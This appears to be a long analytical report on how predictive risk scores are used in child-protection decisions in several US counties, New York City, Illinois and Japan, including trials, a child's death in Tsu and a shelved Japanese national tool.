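The trial included only 170 Black children, and splitting them by score and by access to the tool left as few as 23 in a group. The registered plan included a comparison by race, but it used the full 1-to-20 scale instead of dividing children into low and high scorers. The change was not significant in that version, or when the researchers added race data from hospital records. Every version suggests a smaller gap, but the trial cannot reliably show its size.

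The same caution applies to gaps in harm between groups of children. Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls all had higher harm scores than other children when teams lacked the tool. The tool appeared to cut these gaps by more than half, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but the researchers have since traced that result to an error in how a statistical command handled the data. They also had not planned to compare girls with boys.

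### Better outcomes without more investigations of high scorers

The tool did not lead teams to investigate more of the children who scored high, which is one obvious way it could have helped. Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and in both groups they were hardly more likely to investigate a child with a high score than a child with a low one.

There are sensible reasons for this pattern. The current allegation is often enough to decide whether to investigate, whatever the family's history. Many high scorers also have an open case, and within the past year the agency had investigated 30% of those with the top score, so another visit might add little.

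Grimon and Mills argue that the score reduced harm, even though the teams did not follow it, by helping them choose better for reasons outside the score. Their main evidence comes from children whose reports the teams closed. Among these children, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen a score (p below 0.10). Households with and without scores had started out alike, and the agency did not investigate the closed reports at that point. The lower harm therefore suggests that teams with the tool had sent more of the endangered children for investigation.

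Consistent with this account, investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score and about 11% when it had one. For total harm to fall as well, the investigations must have protected some of these children. Otherwise the same harm would have occurred, but in investigated cases instead of closed ones.

In the meeting notes, teams with a score available were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a long history and left them more time to consider how the new allegation fitted into it. Seeing scores for every child may also have prompted them to consider the whole household. The gains were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty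 or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

The researchers also put this explanation into a simple model. A child's true risk is r, but workers perceive m = r + ε, where ε is random error. Their best estimate of the risk is then

(1 − γ)α + γm, with γ = V(r) / (V(r) + V(ε)).

Here α is the average risk among reported children, and V is variance, a measure of spread. Suppose the average risk is 10 and a child's risk appears from the report to be 16. If the error has the same variance as the true risk, γ is 1/2 and the best estimate is 13. If the tool halves the variance of the error, γ rises to 2/3 and the estimate rises to 14. For a child whose risk appears to be 4, the estimate would fall from 7 to 6. Because clearer information raises some estimates and lowers others, a team can investigate different families without investigating more of them.

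The model assumes that the tool reduces error, so it offers a possible explanation for the results but does not test it. It also leaves out any harm an unnecessary investigation does to a child. The evidence from the notes is only suggestive, because the changes in wording were small and a note-taker's words are a rough guide to what a team was thinking. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of the score from that of a prompt, and any reminder to consider the family's history might have done some of the same good.

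### What the score alone would have done

The trial compared decisions made with the score to decisions made without it. It had no group in which the software decided alone, because the legal rules on when to investigate do not follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimated what such a policy would have done. They ranked the children whose teams had no score by the score the tool had calculated, and supposed that the agency would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated. Comparing this policy with the teams' actual decisions divided the children into four groups.

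| What the team decided | Child in the top 30% by score | Child with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Use the harm that occurred | Assume that closing the report would have done no extra harm |
| Close | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the software, since some of those children probably needed the investigation. For the bottom left cell, the researchers tried a range of assumed values for R, the benefit of an investigation. If a child's harm was y, they used y − R, but never less than the lowest possible harm.

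The estimate is therefore a best case for the software, and the way it is constructed guarantees that it beats unaided people. At realistic values of R, people with the score did slightly better than this best case, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The trial gives moderate evidence that people with the score do better than people alone. They plausibly also do better than the score alone, since the comparison favoured the software, but the trial does not establish this.

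The argument for human judgement in deciding who gets investigated is stronger and relies on fewer assumptions. Ranking children by score alone would have sent more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than workers did without the score. The researchers found no sign that these extra investigations would have reduced harm to those children more than the teams' decisions did.

They also asked whether a default like Allegheny's would have helped. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports the teams closed, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when teams had no score and about 0.1 above when they had one (p = 0.070 for the difference). A rule requiring an investigation might have caught many children whom teams without the score missed, but teams with the score seem to have found most of them already. In this county, a default would probably have added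 investigations with little benefit.

### Douglas County: the score after a first opinion

Douglas County, south of Denver, tested a similar tool by randomly giving some of its screening teams access to the score. It also filmed meetings soon after introducing the tool. Eiermann and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the paper on the trial, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Only some of those reports went to a team with the tool.

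The teams spent about 12 minutes on a typical report. They reviewed the family's history and the new allegation, discussed them and formed a first view. Teams with the tool looked up the score only after that, and were supposed to consider it before making a final decision.

When the score matched the team's view, the discussion usually ended. "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite", one worker said, "you're good". Workers found middling scores annoying because they had to choose between investigating and closing. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. As in the larger county, workers did not discuss the chance of removal shown beside the score.

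When a score contradicted the team, workers looked for faults in the tool and seldom questioned their own decision. Many of their reasons for doubting the score were good. A family with no record could score low even though a recent divorce had set off heavy drinking. A family could score high because of problems the agency had already investigated. Workers also knew whether a counsellor was already helping and how far to trust the person who made the report.

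Other reasons were based on guesses. Workers had three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the tool used. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not include criminal records. The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its own judgment. Workers who examine a score only when they disagree with it can catch some of the tool's errors, but they will become more confident in their own mistakes when the score matches them.

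A high score changed the decision in only two cases, both times by prompting workers to reconsider evidence they already had. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had decided to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open one. A score of 20 made a worker uneasy, and the team contacted the colleagues handling the earlier report and proposed a joint investigation.

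Eiermann and colleagues also found no link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72) and took this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This evidence is weak because so few reports were scored. The data are compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half, or raising them by almost 80%. Even if there were clearly no link, that would not prove the scores rarely changed anyone's mind, because Grimon and Mills also found no link, alongside signs that the tool had improved decisions.

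The transcripts are still the most direct record of how such teams talk about a score. Workers knew that researchers would study the recordings, so they may have followed the procedure more carefully. The county has updated the tool since then, so its teams may use it differently now.

The trial had modest results, according to Eiermann and colleagues' summary. Teams that had the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, possibly because they worried more about missing a child in danger.

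### Mornings with the score, afternoons without

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), the third study, followed a tool in a large western county that it does not name. The study made use of a technical limitation. After the tool's launch in December 2021, the county's software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In each meeting, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour for up to four reports. The screen showed the score with a colour, from green to red, and a label, from "very low" to "very high".

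The researchers found small effects, mainly on low-risk reports. Teams with the score investigated fewer of these and sent more of the rest to a less intrusive track, which requires no formal finding against a parent. The researchers found no comparable change for high-risk reports. The effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often. Workers may have learned to ignore the score, or they may have learned enough from it that they no longer needed it.

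This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Something other than the score must have differed, such as the kinds of report that arrive overnight. The natural remedy is to subtract any gap that existed before the launch, a method called difference-in-differences. The paper's abstract says the study used this method, but its discussion of limitations says unreliable time records made it impossible.

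Much of the main analysis also compares teams that consulted the score with teams that did not. Supervisors chose whether to consult it, so the two sets of reports may have differed from the start. An appendix instead compares reports for which the score was available with those for which it was not. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the share of lowest-risk reports investigated was about 4 percentage points lower when the score was available, though this could be due to chance. For reports labelled "high", the same estimates imply that the share was about 5 points higher, which does not fit well with the paper's conclusion that only low-risk reports were affected.

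Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the colours influenced investigations by comparing reports just above and just below each boundary. Reports just inside red were investigated more often than those just inside orange, as one would expect if teams read red as an instruction. Reports just inside "low" were investigated less often than those just inside "very low", which has no obvious explanation. The other two boundaries made no clear difference. The colours may have some influence, but these mixed results could also arise by chance.

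Because the effects were small, the researchers suggest that agencies consider a stronger rule of investigating every high-risk report unless the team gives a reason not to. They note that the tool predicted later removals better than the county's workers did. But a tool that predicts removals well may not be good at finding children in danger. Grimon and Mills' hospital data provide more direct evidence of danger, and they suggest that such a rule would have achieved little in their county.

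### Do the studies conflict?

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. None found that teams simply followed the score. They differ on whether the score helped, and they largely measured different things. The transcripts show how often a team reversed its decision after seeing the score, but they would not show the effect that Grimon and Mills propose, in which the score changes what a team discusses before it decides.

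When teams hear the score may also matter. In Grimon and Mills' county, teams heard it before their main discussion. In Douglas County, they heard it after forming a view, which they then tended to defend. Hearing the score late protects the team's own judgement, but the score may then have little effect on the decision. The counties, models and methods also differed, so the effect of timing remains a guess until someone tests both orders in the same place.

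The effects in Grimon and Mills' trial could be real even if the scores changed few decisions. The largest improvement concerned about 20 children among more than 2,500 whose teams could see scores. A rare change of mind, like the two in the Douglas transcripts, could matter a great deal if it affected a decision about the right child. But a result that depends on so few children could easily come out differently in a second trial.

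It is also unclear whether the benefit would last. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial, but none for those who entered in the last quarter. They think the last group had too little time for harm to appear in hospital records. That is reasonable, but a fading effect like the one Haim and Vaithianathan report would produce much the same pattern.

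Some of the researchers have ties to the people who build these tools. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the tool that Grimon and Mills tested and helped build Allegheny's. She and Amit Haim do not say in their paper who built the western county's tool. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, but their trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead, and Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the record of which households had them. Eiermann and colleagues had no part in building the Douglas County tool. The most favourable results come from the trial with links to the designers, which is a good reason to repeat it independently. But Vaithianathan's own study found small effects that faded, so the findings do not simply follow the researchers' interests.

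## Japan: software advice on taking a child into custody

In Japan, child consultation centres, run by prefectures and some large cities, receive reports of abuse and can also take anyone under 18 into temporary custody on their own judgement. Custody normally lasts up to two months, and parents cannot veto it. In fiscal 2022 the centres handled 214,843 abuse cases and took a child into custody because of abuse 29,860 times, according to *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025).

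Until June 2025, no court had to approve the first two months of custody. A centre that takes a child without the parents' agreement must now ask a judge for a custody warrant no later than seven days after taking the child. Miyagi Prefecture's *On the changes that judicial review brings to the work of child consultation centres* presents this as a move from administrative discretion to judicial review. No judge reviews a centre's decision to leave a child at home, because that decision needs no warrant.

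### From a checklist to a percentage

Mie Prefecture, in central Japan, began with a paper checklist after two infants died of abuse there in 2012. Its new policy put a child's safety above good relations with the parents and held that taking a child into custody unnecessarily was better than letting a child die, according to the Mie child consultation centre's *On the introduction of an AI-based child abuse support system in Mie Prefecture*. Staff had to consider custody if any of 15 items applied, such as bruising above the neck or losing contact with the family while the centre was guiding them. By 2015 the number of children in emergency custody because of abuse had doubled from 198 in 2012, according to METI Journal's *Utilizing AI to better protect children, anticipate child abuse risks* (2019).

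Kota Takaoka, a psychologist who had helped write the checklists, joined AIST, a national research institute, and used checklist data from about 6,000 of Mie's cases to build a tablet app, AiCAN. All the prefecture's centres have used it since July 2020. From a worker's answers on the risk sheet, the app calculates how often staff took the child into custody in past cases with similar answers. It also estimates how severe the abuse is and how likely it is to recur. AIST's *Development of Child Abuse Response and Decision Making Support System Employing AI* (2021) gives staff inexperience as one reason for the tool: around 40% of the country's child welfare officers had been in the job for less than three years.

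Like the American removal scores, this custody rate reflects official decisions, which can depend on shelter space. Mie's two shelters had 35 places in total, and Kishimoto and Kudo note that centres often cannot take a child because the shelter is full. Takaoka warned in *Research on data collection and AI-based risk evaluation in child abuse response* that a shortage of places could prevent centres from taking children into custody when they wanted to. Each such case lowers the software's custody rate for similar children.

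Caseworkers and their superiors can see the figure, and the centre decides on custody. The figure does not trigger a default decision, so staff can disregard it without approval. The prefecture controls whether the centres use the tool. None of the published accounts mentions anyone telling parents the figure.

### The girl in Tsu

Mie Prefecture's review committee on child abuse deaths (2024) reconstructed the case that made the tool famous. The girl's mother gave birth alone at home in February 2019 and eight days later left her at a hospital's baby hatch, where parents can hand over a newborn they feel unable to raise. The girl lived in infant homes until March 2021, when she joined her mother and two older sisters in the city of Tsu. The centre closed its case the same day.

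On 8 February 2022, the day before the girl's third birthday, her nursery reported bruises on both cheeks and both ears. The girl had said her mother did it. Centre staff went to the home, spoke to the mother first and stayed at the front door, so they never saw the bed and toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. On the risk sheet, they ticked "no" for items they had not checked. They thought the bruises were too slight to attribute to abuse and that the mother was willing to accept guidance, so they decided to leave the girl at home and monitor her.

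A day after that decision, the software produced a custody rate of 39%.

The mother told the centre by phone that month that raising the girl in her current state of mind would not be good for the child. The centre planned a home visit, postponed it and then dropped it when the caseworker changed in April. From 11 July the girl stopped coming to nursery. The nursery asked the centre to visit in August and again in December, but the centre instead checked that her eldest sister was attending school. It did not recognise until 17 May 2023 that about ten months had passed without a meeting with the girl. An ambulance took her to hospital on the night of 25 May, and she died the next morning, aged four. Police arrested her mother in June on suspicion of injury resulting in death.

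### How far the software mattered

In July 2023 The Japan Times reported that the prefecture had decided against custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". Fox News wrongly attributed the decision to the police. It also quoted Mie's governor, Katsuyuki Ichimi, who replied, "The AI figures are only for reference." Ichimi said that no particular percentage determined whether to take a child into custody, and that several people should make the final decision together. He also said that the tool was a major help to the growing number of inexperienced staff.

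The evidence supports the governor on the decision itself. The review committee found that staff had made almost no use of the software's result, which usually became available only the next day. The log contained no sign that the caseworker or a superior had looked at the result on the day they decided. The supplier has since said that its software displays results immediately, which suggests that the delay came from how the centres ran it or from an older version.

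It is less clear whether the figure mattered later. The log evidence covers one day, but the 39% stayed on file for more than a year, without an update, while the warning signs grew. The centre's head later said that it had matched the staff's own view of the case. In the Colorado transcripts, teams never questioned a score that agreed with them, and staff in Tsu could have accepted a reassuring figure in the same way. But nobody has shown that anyone relied on it, and the dropped visits and poor communication that the committee described are enough to explain the failure.

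The 39% figure should not have reassured anyone. Across Japan, centres took custody about once for every seven abuse cases they handled in fiscal 2022. If Mie's rate was similar, 39% was well above average, although it looks low on a scale of 0 to 100%.

The software compared cases using the same risk sheet that staff had filled in badly, so its percentage was not a second opinion. Ticking "no" for an unchecked item made the girl's case resemble milder ones, which probably lowered the percentage. The centre's information also had another gap. Nursery measurements showed that the girl had gained almost no weight in about a year, a possible sign of neglect, but the agencies involved never shared or discussed them.

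Mie's older rule might have served her better. Bruising above the neck alone required staff to consider custody, and the rule also listed losing contact with the child. Staff could still have decided against custody, but the rule needs no calculation, and a worker can apply it while still at the family's door.

The prefecture responded to the death in July 2023 by tightening its checks. Mie Prefecture's *On carrying out measures to prevent a recurrence* requires someone to see, at least once a month, any child who is not attending nursery or school. Previously, a phone call every three months had sometimes been enough. The centre must also reassess the risk whenever a family's situation changes.

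The committee also recommended improving the app and training staff to use it more, and the prefecture later told staff to check its risk evaluation. The case for these measures is weaker, because if the 39% had appeared on the screen in time, it would most likely have confirmed the decision staff were about to make.

### The national tool

In March 2019 ministers decided to speed up development of national software for judging how urgent a case was. AiCAN's *Survey research on the use of AI in responding to child abuse* (2021) records that the company, which supplies Mie, drafted an outline specification for the health ministry. The company says it had no part in the system the government went on to develop. AiCAN also surveyed the country's centres. More than 90% of those that replied did not analyse their own case data, and only about one in ten of those using risk sheets tried to make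 staff fill them in consistently.

Development went ahead anyway and cost about 1 billion yen from fiscal 2021. The developers fitted the model to around 5,000 abuse records. A worker would answer 91 items about a case, such as whether the child was injured and how the parent behaved, and the software would score the need for custody and the chance of further abuse from 0 to 100.

In 2024 the Children and Families Agency, which had taken over the project, tried a near-complete version on 100 past cases with the help of centres in ten local authorities. Senior staff at each centre looked at the custody score and gave their impression. Kishimoto and Kudo report the results from the agency's own papers.

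| Senior staff's view of the custody score | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Too low | 41 |
| Too high | 13 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 |
| None of these objections | 38 |

The first three rows add up to the 62 cases on which the news reports were based. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, described the tool as incorrect in about 60% of cases, and the newspaper Yomiuri also referred to mistakes. But the test compared the scores with the judgments of experienced managers, not with what later happened to the children, so it cannot show how often the software was wrong about danger.

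The managers might have been wrong in some of these cases. They may also have known how the cases ended, which would have made the right score look more obvious than it was at the time. The health ministry's *On the use of AI in child abuse cases* (2022) had already listed the gap between the software's judgement and the instincts of veteran staff among the difficulties. Someone would have had to follow the children's later histories to find out whether the software or the staff were more reliable.

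The managers' objections were still a good reason not to release the tool. Of the scores they considered too high or too low, about three-quarters were too low. A score that is too low can do harm without anyone noticing because staff may stop investigating, whereas one that is too high leads them to investigate further and perhaps discover the error. The risk is greatest with inexperienced staff, whom the tool was meant to help most.

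The software's inputs independently support many of the complaints. Workers could record only whether an item applied, so a small bruise and a serious injury could count the same. Officials also acknowledged that important items were missing, including a child's weight loss, which is the kind of evidence that went unused in Tsu. Adding questions would not have been an easy fix, because staff already found 91 too many.

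The agency concluded that centres would probably not use the tool and that those that did might make wrong decisions because of it. It made the postponement public in December 2024, but most people learned of it from press reports in March 2025. Kishimoto and Kudo argue that public bodies should set the conditions for abandoning such a project before starting it, because Japanese officials find it hard to admit that a programme has failed. Doing so would have helped here, although the agency did at least test the tool and stopped before any centre used it on a live case.

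The agency still wants an AI scoring tool, but one that learns from written case notes instead of tick-boxes. In the meantime, it is pursuing AI for paperwork. A supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 paid for a "nationwide unified" tool to transcribe and summarise interviews and phone calls. In January 2026 the agency invited bids to put nationwide AI tools for the centres on the government's cloud system, together with a new version of the database that authorities use to share information about children in need of protection. The contract runs to March 2027. The notice, the Children and Families Agency's *Design and development work related to the renewal of the information sharing* (2026), does not specify what the tools will do. Its wording closely follows the earlier budget item, so they are probably for transcription and summaries rather than scoring children.

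### Would a judge correct the score?

Under Japan's new custody warrants, a judge might catch a mistake that began with software. No one seems to have tested whether Japanese judges do. The closest evidence is an American experiment by Trail (2024), reported in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*.

Trail recruited about 250 people with experience of child welfare or juvenile law, nearly all practising lawyers. They read about two boys, aged ten and five, in situations based on disputed neglect cases in Texas. Answering as the judge, they rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to take each boy into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. They then saw a low, medium or high risk score, chosen at random, and answered the same questions again. Trail told them the model was 90% accurate.

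The table shows how much second answers differed between people who saw a medium or high score and people who saw a low one, after adjusting for their first answers.

| Decision | Ten-year-old, medium score | Ten-year-old, high score | Five-year-old, medium score | Five-year-old, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take into state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 | +0.37 | +0.79 |
| Place in a foster home | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
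| Leave with his mother | −0.31 | −0.88 | −0.31 | −0.78 |

A high score therefore shifted answers by half a point to one point on the scale, which could change the decision in a close case. People's first answers were still the best predictor of their second, and their confidence barely changed.

Trail concludes that even a medium score pushes lawyers towards removal. The design does not quite support this, because everyone saw a score before answering again. The gap between the medium and low groups could have arisen because medium scores alarmed people, low scores reassured them, or both. A control group that answered twice without seeing a score would have helped distinguish these explanations. Without one, the experiment cannot show how strongly a low score reassures people, which is the most important question after Tsu.

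The study also cannot show that the lawyers made mistakes, because the two cases had no correct answer and people who believe a model is 90% accurate ought to give its score some weight. Trail notes that none of the child-welfare models the paper discusses is that accurate, so real scores might influence lawyers less. The second set of questions began "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which may also have encouraged people to change their answers. Only ten participants were judges, and nobody heard opposing lawyers argue about the score, as a judge in a contested case would.

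Even so, the results make it risky to assume that a court will correct a bad score just because it reviews the case later. One response is to keep scores out of court, as Allegheny County does. Defenders of this policy say it prevents scores from influencing judges. Trail objects that a score which helped start a case is evidence like any other. Parents' lawyers have a professional duty to ask for it, and they cannot challenge a number they have never seen. This argument is strong where the score affected the decision to investigate, because hiding it from the judge does not remove its influence on which families end up in court. But if the judge sees the score, the parents' lawyer also needs to know what it predicts and how often it is wrong.

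Neither approach helps a child whose score is too low. A judge in Japan can refuse a custody warrant that the centre requested partly because of a high score, but has no case to review if the centre relies on a low score and leaves the child at home. The new court check would not have applied to the girl in Tsu, because the centre never tried to take her into custody after the nursery's report.

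## New York City and Illinois: scores that mark open cases for a second look

New York City and Illinois have used scores to select cases for extra attention when a family is already under investigation or receiving services, a later stage than in Allegheny County or Colorado. In New York, senior staff check the investigators' work on the highest-ranked cases. In Illinois, warnings went to the people already handling the cases, and the state dropped the system in 2017.

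### How New York chooses 3,000 investigations

New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), built its own model and has used it since May 2018. Ten days into an investigation, the software estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. An allegation is substantiated when investigators find enough evidence to support it. The software ranks each investigation by the highest estimate for any child involved. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), ACS carries out about 50,000 investigations a year. Its quality assurance unit has time to review about 3,000 of them, or 6%, and chooses those ranked highest.

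ACS calls the predicted outcome "severe harm". Like a removal, this outcome is an official finding, but it is closer to harm because someone has concluded that a child was abused. It excludes neglect, although the news site Defector reported in August 2026 that 75% of the agency's cases in 2023 alleged only neglect.

Most of what the public knows about the inputs comes from an internal audit that reporters obtained for The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). The audited version used 279 variables and learned from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables included earlier injuries, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the carer's physical and mental health, the family's neighbourhood, and the number and length of calls about a child. Defector also lists the state of the home, how the family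 managed money and whether the parent had been abused as a child.

ACS has since retrained the model on investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. It now also uses the model for some families whose cases it handles without a traditional investigation. The city's disclosure describes the inputs only as the agency's own records of past and present involvement with a family, so the public cannot tell how many of the 279 variables remain.

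Reviewers look for gaps in the required paperwork or practice, raise them with the field office and check that staff have dealt with them. A senior specialist may also hold an "action meeting" and tell investigators to take steps they might have skipped. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that these steps can include interviewing relatives and other contacts, referring the family to services, and consulting clinical experts or the agency's family court lawyers.

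According to the internal audit, the model's predictions about flagged cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. At the current volume, that would mean more than 1,500 reviews a year of families in which the predicted abuse does not occur. The audit also found that the model identified past cases of severe harm better than the agency's older criteria, such as a child under one or a carer who used drugs. Without the model, ACS would probably still review some files but choose them less accurately.

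### Who learns of a flag in New York

Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score, so they can't rely on the exact number. But reviewers who know how the unit selects its cases will know that every file they review ranked near the top, and an investigator called to an action meeting may guess that the case did too.

ACS does not tell families or their lawyers about a flag. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, told The Markup that nothing in the documents her office receives from ACS suggests that the agency uses these tools. A judge is therefore unlikely to learn of a flag from parents or their lawyers, and none of the published accounts mentions ACS telling judges. A researcher who conducted 36 interviews with 13 Black parents also writes in Just Tech that families are unaware that software turns their circumstances into risk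 scores.

If the reviewers find nothing missing, they can let a case continue unchanged. Only ACS can change or withdraw the model, and outsiders have limited means of checking the model. City law requires yearly disclosure of such tools, but in May 2026 the NYC Department of Investigation, the city's watchdog, reported that state law significantly restricts its access to ACS records.

### Thousands of near-certain warnings in Illinois

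The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) bought a system called Rapid Safety Feedback. The non-profit Eckerd Connects had developed it in Hillsborough County, Florida, and ran it with the company Mindshare Technology. The software gave children a score from 1 to 100 after someone reported suspected abuse. DCFS described the score as the child's risk of death or serious injury within two years.

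*DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's findings from the department's records that more than 4,100 children had a stated probability of at least 90%, and that 369 of them, all under nine, had a probability of 100%. Yet 17-month-old Semaj Crosby did not get a high score. She was found dead under a couch at her home in April 2017, after at least ten investigations of her family.

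The percentages could not have been literal probabilities. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years, about 3,700 of them would have died or been seriously injured in that time. The state's child welfare inspector general counted 206 deaths in the two years to June 2018 among all children whose families had recently been involved with DCFS, including deaths from illness and accidents. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but about 3,500 of the flagged children would have had to be seriously injured to make up the difference.

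Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and did not mean that the same thing would happen to the child. The degree of resemblance is very different from the probability of harm. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 children will be killed or seriously injured, and that 90% of those 200 and 3% of the other children resemble past victims.

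| | Will be killed or seriously injured | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles past victims | 180 | 2,994 | 3,174 |
| Does not | 20 | 96,806 | 96,826 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

In this hypothetical group, a child who resembles past victims has about a 6% chance of serious harm (180 out of 3,174). That is almost 30 times the average and worth a careful look, but a caseworker who read "90%" would greatly overestimate the risk. Eckerd acknowledged that the wording on the department's screens was confusing and said it had corrected the wording as soon as it learned of the problem. It also blamed errors in the data that DCFS supplied.

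The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme in December 2017. She said the software "(wasn't) predicting any of the bad cases" (Associated Press, 2017). If she was right about all the cases, the failure was serious, but Semaj's case alone does not prove she was right, because any model will miss some children. A fair test would compare the share of later victims who had high scores with the share of all children who had them. Neither Walker's published remarks nor Eckerd's reply includes that comparison.

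### How a flood of alerts uses up attention

Eckerd and the inspector general gave different figures for how common the warnings were. Eckerd said the 4,100 cases were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 it had analysed over two years. *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2019), from the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General, found that case managers received a warning of over 90% in 25% to 50% of the cases analysed. The inspector general may have meant a smaller group, such as families already receiving services, but the report does not explain the difference.

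The difference greatly affects workload. A court agreement limited each Illinois investigator to 153 new investigations a year. If responding properly to an alert took as long as a new investigation, 4,100 alerts would have taken about 27 investigators a year to handle. Alerts on a quarter of 150,000 cases would have taken about 245 investigators a year. The state had 926 investigators over the three years to June 2017, so it might have coped with 4,100 alerts if its investigators had time to spare.

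In those three years, 79% of investigators had at least one month with more than 15 new assignments, according to the state auditor's figures in Miller (2019), in *Audit*. The inspector general estimated that even an investigator with 12 cases had only about nine hours for each, including travel, interviews, paperwork and any court appearance. An hour spent on a false alarm therefore left less time for another child. When a large share of a worker's cases carry the highest warning, the warning also no longer helps the worker decide which family to visit first.

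Staff also lacked the means to act on warnings they believed. Private agencies handled many of the in-home cases and could not refuse any, including some with a stated 99% probability of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018). DCFS offered no extra money for these families, and after the first month its contract paid for only one visit a month. The inspector general argued that such ratings, whether or not they were statistically sound, should have led someone to ask if the child needed more services or court protection.

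More alerts would not necessarily have saved Semaj, because DCFS already knew her family well and a high score would have sent them another overstretched worker. A caseworker visited her home the day before her family reported her missing, and an investigator who went there the next day reported no immediate safety concerns, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Inspector General*. A few months earlier, a manager at the local office had offered a $100 gift card to the investigator who closed the most cases in a month.

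Eckerd said it had recommended giving the scores to experienced reviewers trained on the model, who would work with front-line staff. New York does something similar. It sends a separate unit only as many files as the unit can review, so a badly calibrated model can waste the reviewers' time but can't send every caseworker too many alarms. However, a dangerous case ranked just below the cut-off gets no extra review, even in a month when many families are at high risk.

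### Does a second look help the family?

ACS presents its tools as a way to set priorities. Its director of predictive analytics, Shruti Pandey, describes them as flagging "high-risk cases for support". The agency stresses that staff make every decision about a family. A review can help parents. For example, it might find that an investigator never spoke to the child's teacher or doctor, whose account might clear the parent.

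By the agency's own account, a review can also lead to a consultation with family court lawyers. This may be the right response to real danger, but it can also be a step towards a case against the parents. Even the services may not feel like help. One mother who had suffered domestic violence told Defector that she accepted them because she feared losing her daughter and hoped for nappies and other necessities. Instead she got frequent unannounced visits, and she compared the experience to living with her abuser.

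Critics argue that scrutiny produces some of the faults it finds. Suppose, for example, that each additional check on a harmless family has a 5% chance of turning up something that staff will hold against the parents. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% after four checks and 34% after eight. More checks also make staff more likely to discover real abuse, so the calculation cannot show whether review does more good than harm.

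Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform calls such models self-fulfilling prophecies, because officials who mistake a family's poverty for neglect one year may well make the same mistake the next. This argument is weaker for the model that selects cases for review, because that model predicts findings of physical or sexual abuse. The argument applies more directly to another ACS model, introduced in February 2025, which predicts any substantiated report among families already receiving services. ACS uses it to decide which families' planning meetings its own specialists should attend.

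Retraining could create the same feedback loop as in other child-welfare models, because the newer data include four years in which high-ranked families received extra review. If the reviews prevented abuse, however, they would have the opposite effect.

Nobody can say which effect is larger, because ACS has not studied how review changes the outcome of a case. It told The Markup that designing such an experiment was not feasible. This is hard to accept, because the unit already leaves some 47,000 investigations a year unreviewed, and ACS could compare families just above the cut-off with those just below it. It could also randomly choose which cases near the cut-off to review, while still reviewing those of the highest-scoring children. Such a study would need to track injuries as well as removals, since a rise in removals, like the one in Northampton County, is not by itself proof of harm.

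One ACS tool comes closer to providing the promised support. It identifies families at risk of homelessness so that service providers can help them apply for housing vouchers. A mistaken flag from this tool does a family little harm, but the city has set aside only 100 vouchers.

### What a family would need to contest a flag

A family would first need to know about the flag. But a warning during an investigation might help an abusive parent hide evidence, and telling the caseworker about it would undo the benefit of withholding the score. ACS could reduce both risks by having a separate office notify the family when the investigation closes, or notify the parents' lawyer if the agency goes to court.

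The family would also need to see the facts that went into the score. Katie Valdez, a mother in Manhattan, sued the city in 2026 over more than a year of visits that followed false reports. Her former partner pleaded guilty to making the reports, according to *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026). ACS says state law requires it to look into every report, even one that may be fake. Nothing public shows whether the model flagged her family, but the audited version counted calls, so a malicious caller could have raised a family's score by phoning often.

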